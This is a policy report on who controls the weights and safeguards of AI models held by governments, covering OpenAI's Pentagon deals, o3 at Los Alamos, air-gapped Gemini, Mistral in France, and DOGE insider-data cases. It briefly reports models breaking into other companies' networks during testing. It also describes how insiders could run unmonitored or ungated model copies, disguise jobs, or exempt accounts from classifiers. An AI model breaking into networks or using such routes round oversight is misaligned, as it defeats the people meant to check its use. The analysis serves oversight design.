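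Microsoft, though, had long before put OpenAI's models in classified clouds through its own service, Azure OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) announced that the Pentagon had authorized the service for Impact Level 6 in February 2025. The service was authorized for Microsoft's Top Secret cloud at about the same time. A newer model followed, according to Microsoft's *Announcing GPT 5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret*. Glover (2026), in *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, describes OpenAI's later deal with the Pentagon as the company's first classified work. Both accounts can be right, because Microsoft was the seller in the earlier arrangement.

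Amazon is therefore the more likely operator for the February agreement, but public sources do not confirm this, and there may be more than one operator. The Pentagon's May agreements for classified networks include Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle as well as OpenAI.

The Microsoft route weakens OpenAI's assurances, whoever the operator is. OpenAI describes the safeguards in its own agreement but doesn't mention Microsoft's service. An official who found OpenAI's classifiers inconvenient might be able to use a similar model on Azure, with whatever safeguards Microsoft and the agency had agreed on. The Pentagon may have closed off that route, or Microsoft may run equivalent safeguards there, but OpenAI's published terms don't require either.

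If Amazon is the operator, its standard product can't be what OpenAI described. Amazon advertises that customers can use two of the OpenAI models on Bedrock without sharing data with OpenAI, and that the hardware for the GPT-5.6 models gives operators no access at the chip. A vendor that receives no data cannot check requests against its red lines. A vendor-run safety stack would need something extra, such as OpenAI staff working inside Amazon's region, or Amazon running OpenAI's classifiers and passing on the results. In the second case, Amazon would in practice be running the safeguards, and OpenAI would depend on Amazon's reports.

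### The case for OpenAI's approach, and "safety theater"

The legal terms OpenAI published are fairly permissive. They let the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", wording close to what Anthropic had refused. The clause on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. The original clause on surveillance ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which did not prohibit constrained monitoring.

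After a public backlash, the two sides agreed on firmer language, which OpenAI added to its post on March 2. The new wording states that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance", and the limit covers personal data that the government buys from companies. The next day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that nobody had formally signed the addition. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement. Altman called this "a follow-on modification", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

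The word "intentionally" matters because agencies also collect Americans' data while looking for something else. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether the contracts with all eight companies allow such incidental surveillance. Warren (2026) also complained that the Pentagon had withheld the contract language from Congress, and asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed between February 28 and May 1. The published clauses may therefore be out of date.

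Critics also objected to the word "lawful" on other grounds. One critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said nothing OpenAI had released would stop the Pentagon from changing its own policies later. Mike Masnick, founder of the blog Techdirt, argued that existing intelligence powers already permit forms of surveillance that OpenAI says it prohibits. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it.

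The published text gives that answer little support. It cites one Pentagon directive by its exact date, January 25, 2023, but that reference concerns weapons testing. The requirement for human control depends on whatever law or policy demands, and the text doesn't tie that law or policy to a date. The text cites the surveillance statutes by their usual names, which lawyers normally read to include later amendments. An unpublished clause could still fix the rules in place, but on the available text the critics have the better argument.

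OpenAI's argument rests mostly on the technical safeguards. It says other vendors "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. Judge Lin's findings support that description of Claude Gov. OpenAI's design would at least give a second institution a chance to notice a breach.

Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. That charge is fair if the classifiers only record scores that nobody outside the Pentagon reads, or if the operator can easily run the model without them, but not if OpenAI's cleared staff can read the flagged requests and cut off an account. The public evidence doesn't show which is true. OpenAI says it is confident that mass surveillance with its models "cannot happen", but its own description of the arrangement doesn't justify that claim. A safer claim is that surveillance through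 the official system would be harder to hide.

Termination is also of limited use, because OpenAI first has to discover a breach and then needs the operator, which has its own business with the Pentagon, to shut the model down. OpenAI also has to consider what happened to Anthropic. Under the D.C. Circuit majority's reading of the 2018 supply chain law, a vendor can "manipulate" a product by openly building limits into it. A company that tightened its classifiers during a dispute would fit that reading at least as well as Anthropic did.

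### The contract papers

Better evidence came out in September 2026. The Intercept, a news organization, had sued under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the government released more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. They cover the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, signed in June 2025, and with Anthropic, Google and xAI, signed that July, along with later amendments. Each contract was worth up to $200 million. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes the main findings.

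One amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated February 27, 2026, the day of the classified deal, supports part of OpenAI's account. It has company engineers working within the military to help staff set up and use the system. They can go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. This puts OpenAI's people close to the work, but the clause gives them the job of helping the customer and no duty to police how the system is used. An engineer whose daily work depends on a commander's goodwill is in a poor position to report that commander, and secrecy rules would limit what the engineer could tell colleagues back at OpenAI.

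The same amendment has a section titled "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it. If OpenAI has a contractual right to run classifiers and read their results, this section would be a natural place for it. But the title could equally refer to the Pentagon's oversight of the system or to periodic review by a committee, so on its own it is very weak support for OpenAI's claim that it controls the safety stack.

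None of the released papers for xAI or Google contains such a section, but the only released contract for classified deployment is OpenAI's. The Intercept was still waiting for the government to produce the equivalent documents for the other companies, and those documents may contain similar sections. The released papers therefore don't establish that OpenAI won a protection its competitors didn't ask for.

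The Intercept's article quotes no contract terms on who stores the weights, who hosts the model, or what rights the government acquires in it. Such terms could be redacted or in passages the article doesn't quote. Public contract databases list only dates and dollar amounts. HigherGov, which tracks federal awards, shows that OpenAI's agreement now runs until June 15, 2027, a year longer than before. Unless the Pentagon extends the agreement again, the operator will need instructions about the weights by then.

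### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The released papers also include a request that bears on the weights. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that an updated contract labeled "P00003" calls for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003.

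OpenAI denies agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the signed agreement does not contain it. The Pentagon also says The Intercept received a draft. But the Freedom of Information Act request asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer for the Pentagon at first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested that there might be some confusion.

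A clerical mistake is plausible in a 400-page release, and OpenAI's denial is specific enough that the signed contract could easily disprove it. But the lawyer's first answer is hard to dismiss, because The Intercept had specifically asked for confirmation of the document's status. The signed P00003, with the relevant paragraph unredacted, would settle the matter. In both sides' explanations, the Pentagon asked for the language.

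The request matters for custody because trained refusals are the only safeguard that stays with a copied file. If OpenAI trained a model to refuse very little and relied on classifiers to stop misuse, the official system could be just as safe as before. But a copy of the weights without the classifiers would be much more useful to a faction, which would have few refusals to train away. OpenAI's promise not to supply "guardrails off" models doesn't rule this out, since a model that rarely refuses has still had some safety training. OpenAI does say it remains unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work.

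### GenAI.mil, the unclassified counterpart

Most military users will access OpenAI's model through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. The platform opened in December 2025 to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as its first model. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on August 31, 2026. Breaking Defense (2026) had reported Grok's arrival just before Christmas 2025, so a limited version may have come first. All three models are approved for Impact Level 5.

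OpenAI had announced its part on February 9, and Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) attributes the wait to months of security testing. ChatGPT Mil is a custom version of ChatGPT for tasks such as summarizing policy documents and drafting contracts. According to OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), the system runs in "authorized government cloud infrastructure", has safeguards in both the model and the platform, and supports "all lawful uses". Users' data stays in the government environment, and OpenAI does not train its public or commercial models on it.

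OpenAI doesn't name the cloud here either, but Amazon again looks likely. In OpenAI's table of government products, the only products with Impact Level 5 approval run in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's region for government customers. AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) dates an approval at that level to June 25, about two months before ChatGPT Mil opened. OpenAI also sells ChatGPT Gov, which agencies host themselves on Microsoft's cloud.

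In the GenAI.mil announcement, OpenAI mentions safeguards but doesn't repeat its February promises that its own staff will run them, read flagged requests and check for breaches of its red lines. If the data stays isolated in the government environment, OpenAI may see very little of it. This may be acceptable for travel forms and compliance checklists, but a database of Americans' addresses and purchases can also be entirely unclassified, and ordinary text analysis is enough to search it. GenAI.mil is therefore a practical place to run domestic surveillance, and its published safeguards are weaker than those for the classified deployment.

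Having several vendors on one platform can also weaken each vendor's safeguards. A Pentagon official told Nextgov that people should be able to choose the model they prefer for a task. That choice makes sense for the work and reduces the Pentagon's dependence on any one company, but it also lets a user paste a request that ChatGPT refuses into Gemini or Grok. For anything all three can do, the most permissive model effectively sets the limit, unless the Pentagon runs its own checks across the whole platform.

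### The copy that OpenAI keeps

Besides monitoring how its models are used, OpenAI holds the original weights and other versions that it has never given to the Pentagon. Safety training comes after a model has learned most of what it knows, so a vendor has, at least for a time, a version with little or no training to refuse. OpenAI can therefore make for itself the "non-safety trained models" that it promises not to supply.

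The Pentagon's Impact Levels, security testing, access rules and logging apply to systems that handle the government's information, not to the copies of a model that OpenAI keeps. When OpenAI deploys a model in a classified region, it installs a duplicate and keeps the original on machines it owns or rents to serve other customers, do research and train the next version. OpenAI's leaders, or a few employees with enough access to start a private instance, could use the original to plan a lobbying campaign or break into a competitor's network, and the Pentagon's monitoring would not detect it.

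OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models broke into other companies' computer networks during testing, as The Intercept notes. These incidents show that a model can do damage before it reaches a customer, when the customer's safeguards have no effect. They are not evidence that anyone deliberately ran an ungated copy.

Vendor-run safeguards give the company a second kind of power. Someone who maintains the classifiers knows what they miss and may be able to exempt a particular account. An OpenAI engineer who wanted to help a faction in the Pentagon could use either means, without copying the weights. The Pentagon can guard against this by requiring a second person, from a different institution, to approve every change to the safety stack and by keeping its own record of the changes. That would slow urgent fixes and give the government a say over safeguards that OpenAI wants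 to control alone.

A contract can regulate some of the vendor's own operations. The Pentagon could require OpenAI to log every use of its most capable models, let outside inspectors examine the logs, limit how many people can start an instance without safeguards, and report any unauthorized copy within a day. If OpenAI broke those terms, the Pentagon could withhold payment or sue. OpenAI would therefore have a reason to police its own staff, and an honest employee would have a rule to cite.

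In the released contracts, all four companies agreed to brief the Pentagon on how well their frontier models perform and to forecast the risks of future ones. But a performance briefing doesn't reveal who has been running a model or for what purpose. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that relying on companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. Her objection is even stronger for secret copies, since the people running them might be the ones who would write the report.

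Inspectors with access to the vendor's machines would improve on self-reporting, but they would depend on records that the vendor's engineers could alter. A purchase contract also gives the government limited leverage. The Pentagon can threaten to stop buying, but it wants the next model, and OpenAI has many other customers. Ending the contract would remove the Pentagon's copy of the weights only if the operator deleted it, and OpenAI would keep its own. A buyer could ask to own the weights, but a vendor would have little reason to give up the product its business depends on.

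The government has more control over anything OpenAI adds for it inside the classified region. If engineers fine-tune a model there on classified documents, the new weights may reveal some of that material, so secrecy rules should keep them in the region. A contract can also give the government ownership of the changes and forbid OpenAI to take the tuned model out. OpenAI would still have the original model, which has nearly all of the tuned model's abilities.

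## Models on government premises: Los Alamos, Google's sealed hardware and the French military

OpenAI's safeguards on the Pentagon's classified networks depend on a cloud company that owns the machines. Some government bodies instead keep the model in their own buildings. Los Alamos National Laboratory runs an OpenAI model on its own supercomputer. Google sells machines that run its Gemini models in a customer's data center with no outside connection. The French armed forces ministry has an agreement to use models from Mistral AI, a Paris company, on French infrastructure. All three buyers may have the weights on disks on site, but they can read them only if they can decrypt the disks.

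### The delivery to Los Alamos

Los Alamos is one of three laboratories that maintain US nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced a plan in January to install OpenAI's o-series models, which reason before they answer, on its newest supercomputer, Venado. The laboratory would then move Venado to a classified network and share it with the other two weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

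An OpenAI representative arrived that May with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. The original account of the delivery is Joshua Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, published by Vox on April 2, 2026. Keating visited the laboratory eight months after the delivery, so he probably heard the story from staff there. Neither the laboratory nor OpenAI mentions the briefcases in its announcements.

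Guards and locks protected the weights in transit. Once someone had copied the weights to the laboratory's storage, their safety depended on the people who run that storage. The drives in the briefcases still held a copy, which somebody had to wipe, lock up or return to OpenAI. Vox doesn't report what happened to the drives.

According to Vox, Venado moved to the secure network in August 2025, after a period in which scientists used o3 for all sorts of research. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) wrote on August 28 only that the move had happened "earlier this year". If Vox is right, o3 spent about three months on a less restricted machine, and any backup from those months could have stayed behind when Venado moved. There is no sign that this happened, but an inventory of copies would have to cover those months too.

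### Who runs Venado

Los Alamos belongs to the government, but a private company, Triad National Security, manages it under contract for the NNSA, so the people with administrator accounts on Venado probably work for Triad. Even on government premises, a contractor's employees can have the most direct access to the weights.

Researchers at the three laboratories use o3 through a chat window on their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT, and this doesn't give them the weights file. An administrator who can read Venado's storage and assign its chips to a job probably has all five powers over the copy, unless OpenAI delivered the weights in a form that only an approved program can decrypt, which nothing in the announcements suggests.

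OpenAI's published role after delivery is small. Its *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) promises "careful and selective review of use cases" for nuclear security work, along with safety advice from OpenAI researchers who have clearances. It doesn't specify who reviews projects or who can reject them. This kind of review looks at a proposal, so a researcher with an approved project can still type something quite different into the model a month later. OpenAI doesn't mention running classifiers on Venado, reading the logs or being able to stop an instance. It later promised to run classifiers under its cloud-only deal with the Pentagon.

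Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* reported that OpenAI and Microsoft would deploy the model together. Microsoft already packages OpenAI's models for classified clouds, so it may have supplied the software that runs o3. That software determines which logs exist and which safeguards run around the model. Neither company has explained what Microsoft did.

Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory appears to have announced a successor to o3 on Venado, although a classified site could replace a model secretly. When Keating visited, the laboratory expected two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision, in the summer of 2026, one for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) gives 2027 and 2028 for full deployment, with only a first test server due that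 summer, so either the schedule has slipped or Vox described an early stage of it. The department names Hewlett Packard Enterprise and NVIDIA as the hardware suppliers but does not name an AI vendor.

Supercomputers at Los Alamos now last about three to five years, so the laboratory could retire Venado, built in 2024, as early as 2027. Someone will then have to decide what to do with the disks that hold OpenAI's o3 model. It may be impossible to return them to OpenAI if anyone has trained the model further on weapons data. The laboratory has results from more than 1,000 nuclear tests, which Vox describes as training data for AI, though it doesn't say that staff have trained o3 on them.

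### Versions for government testers

Governments also get access to models to test them. Testers who want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon learn little from a refusal, so they have good reason to ask for a version with weaker safeguards. If the vendor hosts that version, the vendor keeps the weights. But if the test questions are secret, the agency may want to run the model on its own classified machine, and it would then hold the weights of a model that already rarely refuses.

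OpenAI says it has worked with Los Alamos to assess whether its most advanced models could help create bioweapons, and the laboratory mentions assessing the reasoning of o1, an earlier o-series model. Neither describes the version the testers used or says where it ran, so their announcements don't establish that US evaluators received a model with reduced safeguards.

The disputed Pentagon document on OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates" doesn't settle what independent government evaluators get. Biddle reports that the phrase defines "OpenAI Mission Models", which OpenAI was to deliver under a heading that begins "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement". But the models were for "national security use cases", so the Pentagon was asking for them as a customer that wanted to use them. The February 27 contract for classified networks has the same heading, but all the text beneath it is redacted,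 so it doesn't settle the question either.

### Having the disk without the key

Encryption can let an agency hold a disk containing a model without being able to run the model. The vendor encrypts the weights before delivery, and they are useless without the key. To run the model, however, a computer has to decrypt the weights in its working memory, and Jang explains in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that the operating system and the provider's administrative tools can normally read that memory. Confidential computing blocks this access with a special chip that keeps part of the memory encrypted, even from the machine's administrators. When a program loads, the chip measures it and signs the measurement with a secret that the manufacturer built in. A key service releases the key only if the signature is valid and the measurement matches an approved program. The agency can then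 switch the machine off, wipe it or move it to another building, but it can run the model only inside an approved program, and it can't train away the model's refusals unless that program allows it.

The arrangement's strength depends on who controls the key service. In a connected data center, the vendor can run the service from its own offices and refuse requests. An air-gapped machine can't contact the vendor, so the service has to be on the premises, with its rules set in advance. If the agency's staff can add a program to the approved list, they can run an ungated copy.

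Protective chips have also failed before. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2018 attack called Foreshadow, which read memory that Intel's SGX technology was supposed to protect, and three more classes of attack on SGX in 2019. These attacks targeted older general-purpose processors, so they are weak evidence about today's AI accelerators. Still, an agency with the machine in its own building can attack it for years without anyone outside noticing, which would be much harder for a few employees working in secret.

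### Gemini in a customer's data center

Google Distributed Cloud is a version of Google's cloud that runs in someone else's building. Google Cloud sells a connected version for the customer's own hardware and an air-gapped version on hardware that Google supplies. The air-gapped racks can stay disconnected "in perpetuity", according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks*. The Google executive in charge of the product announced Gemini for the platform in April 2025 (Shirodkar, 2025). SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* reports that early users included three Singapore government bodies, among them GovTech Singapore and the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies.

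The Pentagon could also use the platform. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists services with provisional authorization for Impact Level 6, so Gemini could plausibly run there under Google's May 2026 agreement for classified networks. The Pentagon hasn't disclosed where the model runs.

Google's documentation is clearest about the keys to the customer's own data. Google Cloud's *Encryption at rest* says that each storage volume has its own key, kept in a tamper-resistant device called a hardware security module. The customer's platform administrators can monitor, audit and delete these keys. Deleting a key makes the data it protects unreadable, and Google recommends that customers delete their keys when they leave the service.

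But Google defines customer data as what customers and their users put into the system. Gemini's weights come from Google, so this documentation doesn't establish who has the keys to them. If the weights sit on a volume whose key the customer can delete, the customer could destroy its copy of Gemini without being able to read it. That would be useful at the end of a contract, although Google would need a way to confirm the deletion.

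Some evidence suggests that the hardware also protects the model. *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes a product from the cloud company Cirrascale, a Google-certified Dell machine with eight NVIDIA accelerators and confidential computing. NVIDIA says the protections in its work with Google hold against unauthorized parties, "including the infrastructure operators". Companies often sell confidential computing to customers worried that others could read their data. Protecting Google's weights from the customer takes the same technology but different rules in the key service, and Google would have to set those rules.

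The headline on the Cirrascale story adds that Gemini can "vanish when you pull the plug". If so, the usable weights probably exist only in working memory. Anyone who stole the server would get no usable copy of the model, but an agency that lost power would need a working key service, and perhaps the vendor's help, to restart it.

It is less clear who administers an air-gapped system. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* says customers "host, control, and manage" it themselves. The datasheet advertises "a fully managed cloud experience", and *Google Distributed Cloud* offers a version that a partner company operates. These descriptions can all be true because customers can choose different arrangements. A buyer therefore has to check its contract to find out whether the administrators work for the agency, Google or a third company.

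Updates raise the same problem. Google advertises a "Google-managed software lifecycle" for the connected version. An air-gapped system can't download anything, so someone, presumably the operator, has to carry each update into the building and install it. An operator who can refuse an update can keep using an old model or old safeguards after Google has replaced them.

### Mistral and the French ministry

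France's main concern is foreign suppliers. *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the French government barred its civil servants from using AI such as ChatGPT and required them to use a French model. The armed forces ministry had already signed a first accord with Mistral, a French company, in March 2025 through its AI agency, AMIAD, and a three-year framework agreement followed on December 16. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* attributes the choice partly to the risk of relying on models subject to US cloud and data laws.

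The hosting terms are public only in outline. Mistral says its products will run "on France's own infrastructure", with "full control over critical data and technologies" (Marchandon, 2026, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*). That infrastructure could be the ministry's machines, another state body's, or a French company's data center. The agreement also covers the Atomic Energy Commission, which designs France's nuclear warheads, the aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service, so there may be copies of the models in several places.

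The Ministère des Armées has machines suitable for running Mistral's models. Before the framework agreement, it had launched a generative AI platform called GenIAl on its internal network, using computing capacity it had bought and installed there. It also has Asgard, a classified supercomputer for AI. Putting the models on one or both would make sense, but the published terms don't confirm that.

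Mistral's role goes beyond delivering a model, since it has said publicly that it would fine-tune models on defense data. To do that, its engineers need access to the ministry's machines, or the ministry has to send them data. Either way, fine-tuning produces new weights, and the public terms don't cover who owns them or whether Mistral may keep a copy.

The planned uses could spread the copies further. *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026) lists drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and controlling a robotic unit called Pendragon. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) adds research on embedded systems, meaning computers built into equipment. A model inside a robot may be much smaller than one in a data center, but the enemy can capture the robot, and few people will be there to see who loads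 what onto it.

A domestic vendor gives France legal advantages. French courts have authority over Mistral, and the US government can't order the company to cut off the French army as it could an American company. Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models, so the ministry can keep running those without anyone's permission. For closed models, the ministry still depends on a private company for the next version. A French administrator with the weights and the keys can also start an extra instance as easily as an American administrator can.

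The table compares the three cases on the four questions that matter in a purchase.

| | o3 at Los Alamos | Air-gapped Gemini | Mistral in France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the weights | The laboratory, which Triad manages | The customer's site, on hardware that Google supplies or certifies | "France's own infrastructure", owner not public |
| Who can start or alter a copy | Probably Triad's administrators | The operator can start it; altering it depends on the keys to the weights | Not public, though Mistral does some of the fine-tuning |
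| Who sees the logs | Probably Triad and the NNSA | The customer, and any partner that operates the system | Not public |
| What happens at the end | Not public | The customer can delete the keys to its own data; terms for the weights are not public | The framework lasts three years; terms for the weights are not public |

### The case for a government-held copy

The most practical reason for a government to have its own copy of a model is to keep access to it. A government can lose a hosted model if the vendor goes bankrupt, retires the version or falls out with its customer. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was surprised by how fast people there "became dependent" on the model. Aric Hagberg, who leads the laboratory's computational sciences division, said that for the first time on a really big scale, the laboratory was not in a leadership role.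 An institution that relies on a model it can't build has good reason to want a copy that nobody else can switch off. Scientists may also need the same version for years to repeat a calculation.

A model copy kept on government premises does become outdated, though, and o3 on Venado may be an example of the systems "trapped in amber" that worried the D.C. Circuit.

Secrecy is a strong reason for a weapons laboratory to run models on its own premises. A question about a warhead can reveal a design problem even if the answer is useless, so the laboratory can't let ordinary vendor employees read the prompts. A disconnected machine keeps the prompts inside the building, so the government doesn't have to trust a company's promise about what its staff will read. Some of the laboratory's nuclear data is so sensitive that it stays on tapes, away from any accessible network.

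Another argument is based on democratic authority. Many people would rather have an elected government, under its own laws, decide how to use a military tool than leave the decision to executives who answer to shareholders. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who also sharply criticizes weak safeguards, told The Intercept it was worrying that private corporations get to make decisions in warfare that are ultimately the state's responsibility. If the vendor can't switch the model off, it has no veto over an operation, whether lawful or unlawful.

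These arguments have different requirements. Secrecy requires a disconnected machine and trustworthy people around it, but not the power to decrypt the weights. Continuity mostly requires a machine that keeps working without the vendor, and sealed hardware can provide that if its key service is on site and the license doesn't expire when the agency needs the model. Fully escaping the vendor's veto requires decrypted weights, because the agency would have to alter them to remove trained refusals. So an agency that asks for the keys as well as the machine is asking for the ability to change the model's behavior, and it should have to explain why.

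Agencies can have honest reasons for that, as the CDC's trouble with refusals showed, but it seems reasonable for most of them to wait for the vendor to fix such a problem. A nuclear laboratory has a better case for an exception than an office that summarizes contracts.

### The second instance that nobody outside can see

An air gap keeps secrets in, but it also keeps the vendor from noticing misuse. Fortanix's *Agentic AI with verifiable trust security sovereignty for AI factories and enterprises* correctly points out that an air gap doesn't protect against administrators or people with physical access. Fortanix does have an interest in stressing this, because it sells products for the problem.

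Suppose two administrators at a site like Los Alamos wanted a private copy of o3. The model runs on Venado's 2,560 combined processor-and-accelerator chips. If one instance needs 16 of them, a second would use about 0.6 percent of the machine and be easy to mistake for a test or a scientist's overnight job. As on Claude's platform, the administrators wouldn't need to move the file, and they could give the job a dull name. Supercomputers normally keep a record of every job, and a colleague might look at that record. OpenAI's researchers, whose published role is to advise, would have no reason to see it.

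Getting the file out of the building would be harder. Weapons laboratories have guards, searches and strict rules about portable drives, and people who break those rules risk prison. A government site may therefore protect weights from theft better than a commercial data center. The rules do much less to stop an official with authority over the laboratory from ordering a copy for another agency, which staff might treat as an ordinary transfer between secure systems. Even if the contract forbade this, OpenAI would need someone at the laboratory to report the breach, and secrecy rules could prevent that.

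If the key service on sealed hardware releases the weights only to a program that includes the classifiers and the logging, an administrator can't start an instance without them. But the administrator may still be able to start a second approved instance and send its logs somewhere that nobody reads. Confidential computing checks which program is running, but doesn't by itself count the instances or make anyone look at the records. A vendor that wanted to limit the number of instances would have to build the limit into the key service before delivery, and even then would learn of a violation only when someone brought the records out of the facility.

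The size of the installation also affects how easily a few people could use it unobserved. Venado fills dozens of cabinets, and three laboratories compete for time on it, so many people have an interest in how it is used. Cirrascale's version of Gemini runs on one server. An agency could put that server in a locked room controlled by two or three people, who could run whatever its approved software allows without anyone else in the agency seeing their prompts.

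## How a small group can copy a government system: the 2025 DOGE disclosures and the case for outside logs

There is no well-documented public case of officials secretly running a copy of their government's AI model. The closest parallels involve data rather than model weights. In 2025, two federal employees alleged that people from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had copied or removed sensitive records at their agencies. No investigator has publicly confirmed the central allegation in either case. But both employees described in detail how a few people with administrator accounts could get past an agency's controls, and later reviews found large gaps in what the agencies could reconstruct.

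President Trump created DOGE by executive order on January 20, 2025, to modernize federal technology, and small DOGE teams then joined individual agencies. The order told agency heads to give DOGE full and prompt access to all unclassified records and computer systems, according to GAO's *DOGE* (2026). (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.)

### The copy of the Social Security records

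Charles Borges was the chief data officer of the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and issues Americans' identity numbers. His lawyers sent his allegations to Congress on August 26, 2025, in Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025). The allegations concern NUMIDENT, a database that holds the name, birthplace, citizenship and parents' names of everyone who has applied for a Social Security card.

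In Borges's account, an official linked to DOGE asked on June 10, 2025, for a cloud environment that could receive NUMIDENT, to improve how the agency exchanges data. By the next day the request also included full administrator rights. A career official rated the risk very high and recommended keeping real records out, obtaining a formal security authorization, and involving the division that normally administers the agency's cloud accounts. The agency granted the administrator rights on June 24, and a DOGE-affiliated official approved the transfer of live records the next day. On July 15 the chief information officer, who had also come from DOGE, authorized the project and wrote that he accepted all its risks.

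Michigan Public (2025) reported that the alleged copy stayed in a private section of the agency's own cloud. Borges complained that the people who used the account also ran it, and that nobody outside their group could see who opened the records or what code they ran on them. His job required him to have this information. When he asked for it, he learned that the agency's lawyers had advised staff not to answer him.

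Borges relied on emails and on what colleagues told him, and he did not claim that anyone had stolen or misused the records. DOGE's access also had a legal basis by the time of the first request, because four days earlier, on June 6, the Supreme Court had suspended an order that kept DOGE away from the agency's personal data.

In January 2026, the SSA assured two senators that its data was "secure and managed under strict security protocols" (Bracken, 2026, *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE’s SSA moves after ‘inadequate responses’*). Days later, government lawyers had to correct what they had told a court in a lawsuit brought by labor unions, and a lawyer for the unions forwarded the corrections to the appeals court (Swift, 2026, *AFSCME v. SSA*). The SSA disclosed in the corrections that DOGE team members had shared data through an unapproved outside server between March 7 and March 17, 2025.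 The agency had told the court that it monitored its network continuously, yet it learned about the server only from a review of records it obtained in October or later. It could not determine what data the team had put on the server or whether the data was still there.

This filing makes Borges's general worry more credible, because the agency conceded that its monitoring had missed a data transfer by insiders. American Oversight's *What Did DOGE Do With Your Data?* goes too far in saying the filing "seemingly confirmed" his allegations, since the filing deals mostly with March 2025 and does not mention the cloud copy he described.

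The SSA's commissioner, Bisignano (2026), told the Senate in February that the agency had searched emails and examined the hardware of the people involved. It found no evidence that data had reached a political group that one DOGE team member had signed a data agreement with. He also said that new leadership and a reorganization, in place from June 2025, had tightened controls. But Borges dates the copy to June and July 2025, while those changes were under way.

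Another complaint surfaced in March 2026, when a whistleblower alleged that a former DOGE engineer claimed to have kept two Social Security databases, at least one of them on a thumb drive (Fowler, Joffe-Block and Bond, 2026, *The government is investigating new claims that DOGE misused Social Security data*). The SSA replied that everyone named had "strongly refuted" this, and the Washington Post, which broke the story, could not verify it. The agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, told Congress that month that it was reviewing an anonymous complaint about a former DOGE employee's use of the data.

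### Missing records at the labor board

Daniel Berulis worked on cloud systems at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which handles disputes between employers and unions. His lawyers sent his sworn declaration to Congress on April 14 as part of Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025). He stated that in early March a superior passed on an instruction to give DOGE staff the most powerful kind of administrator account and to keep no record of creating it. Such accounts had higher privileges than the chief information officer's. Their holders could restrict what other administrators saw and, in some applications, remove logs.

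Over the following days, Berulis found a gap in the records, a monitoring tool that someone had switched off, and about 10 gigabytes of data leaving the system that holds the board's cases. Some of his best evidence came from records that had little to do with security. The cloud bill had risen 8 percent in a month with no new resources to explain it, and the network equipment had counted the outgoing traffic. He conceded that, with so many logs missing, it was "impossible to definitively prove" what had left. The security staff decided to report this to the federal team that investigates such incidents, but in early April they were told to drop the report.

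Berulis saw the traffic and the missing records himself, but he heard about the instruction from someone else and could not link the transfer to particular accounts, so his declaration is better evidence that something left the system than of who took it.

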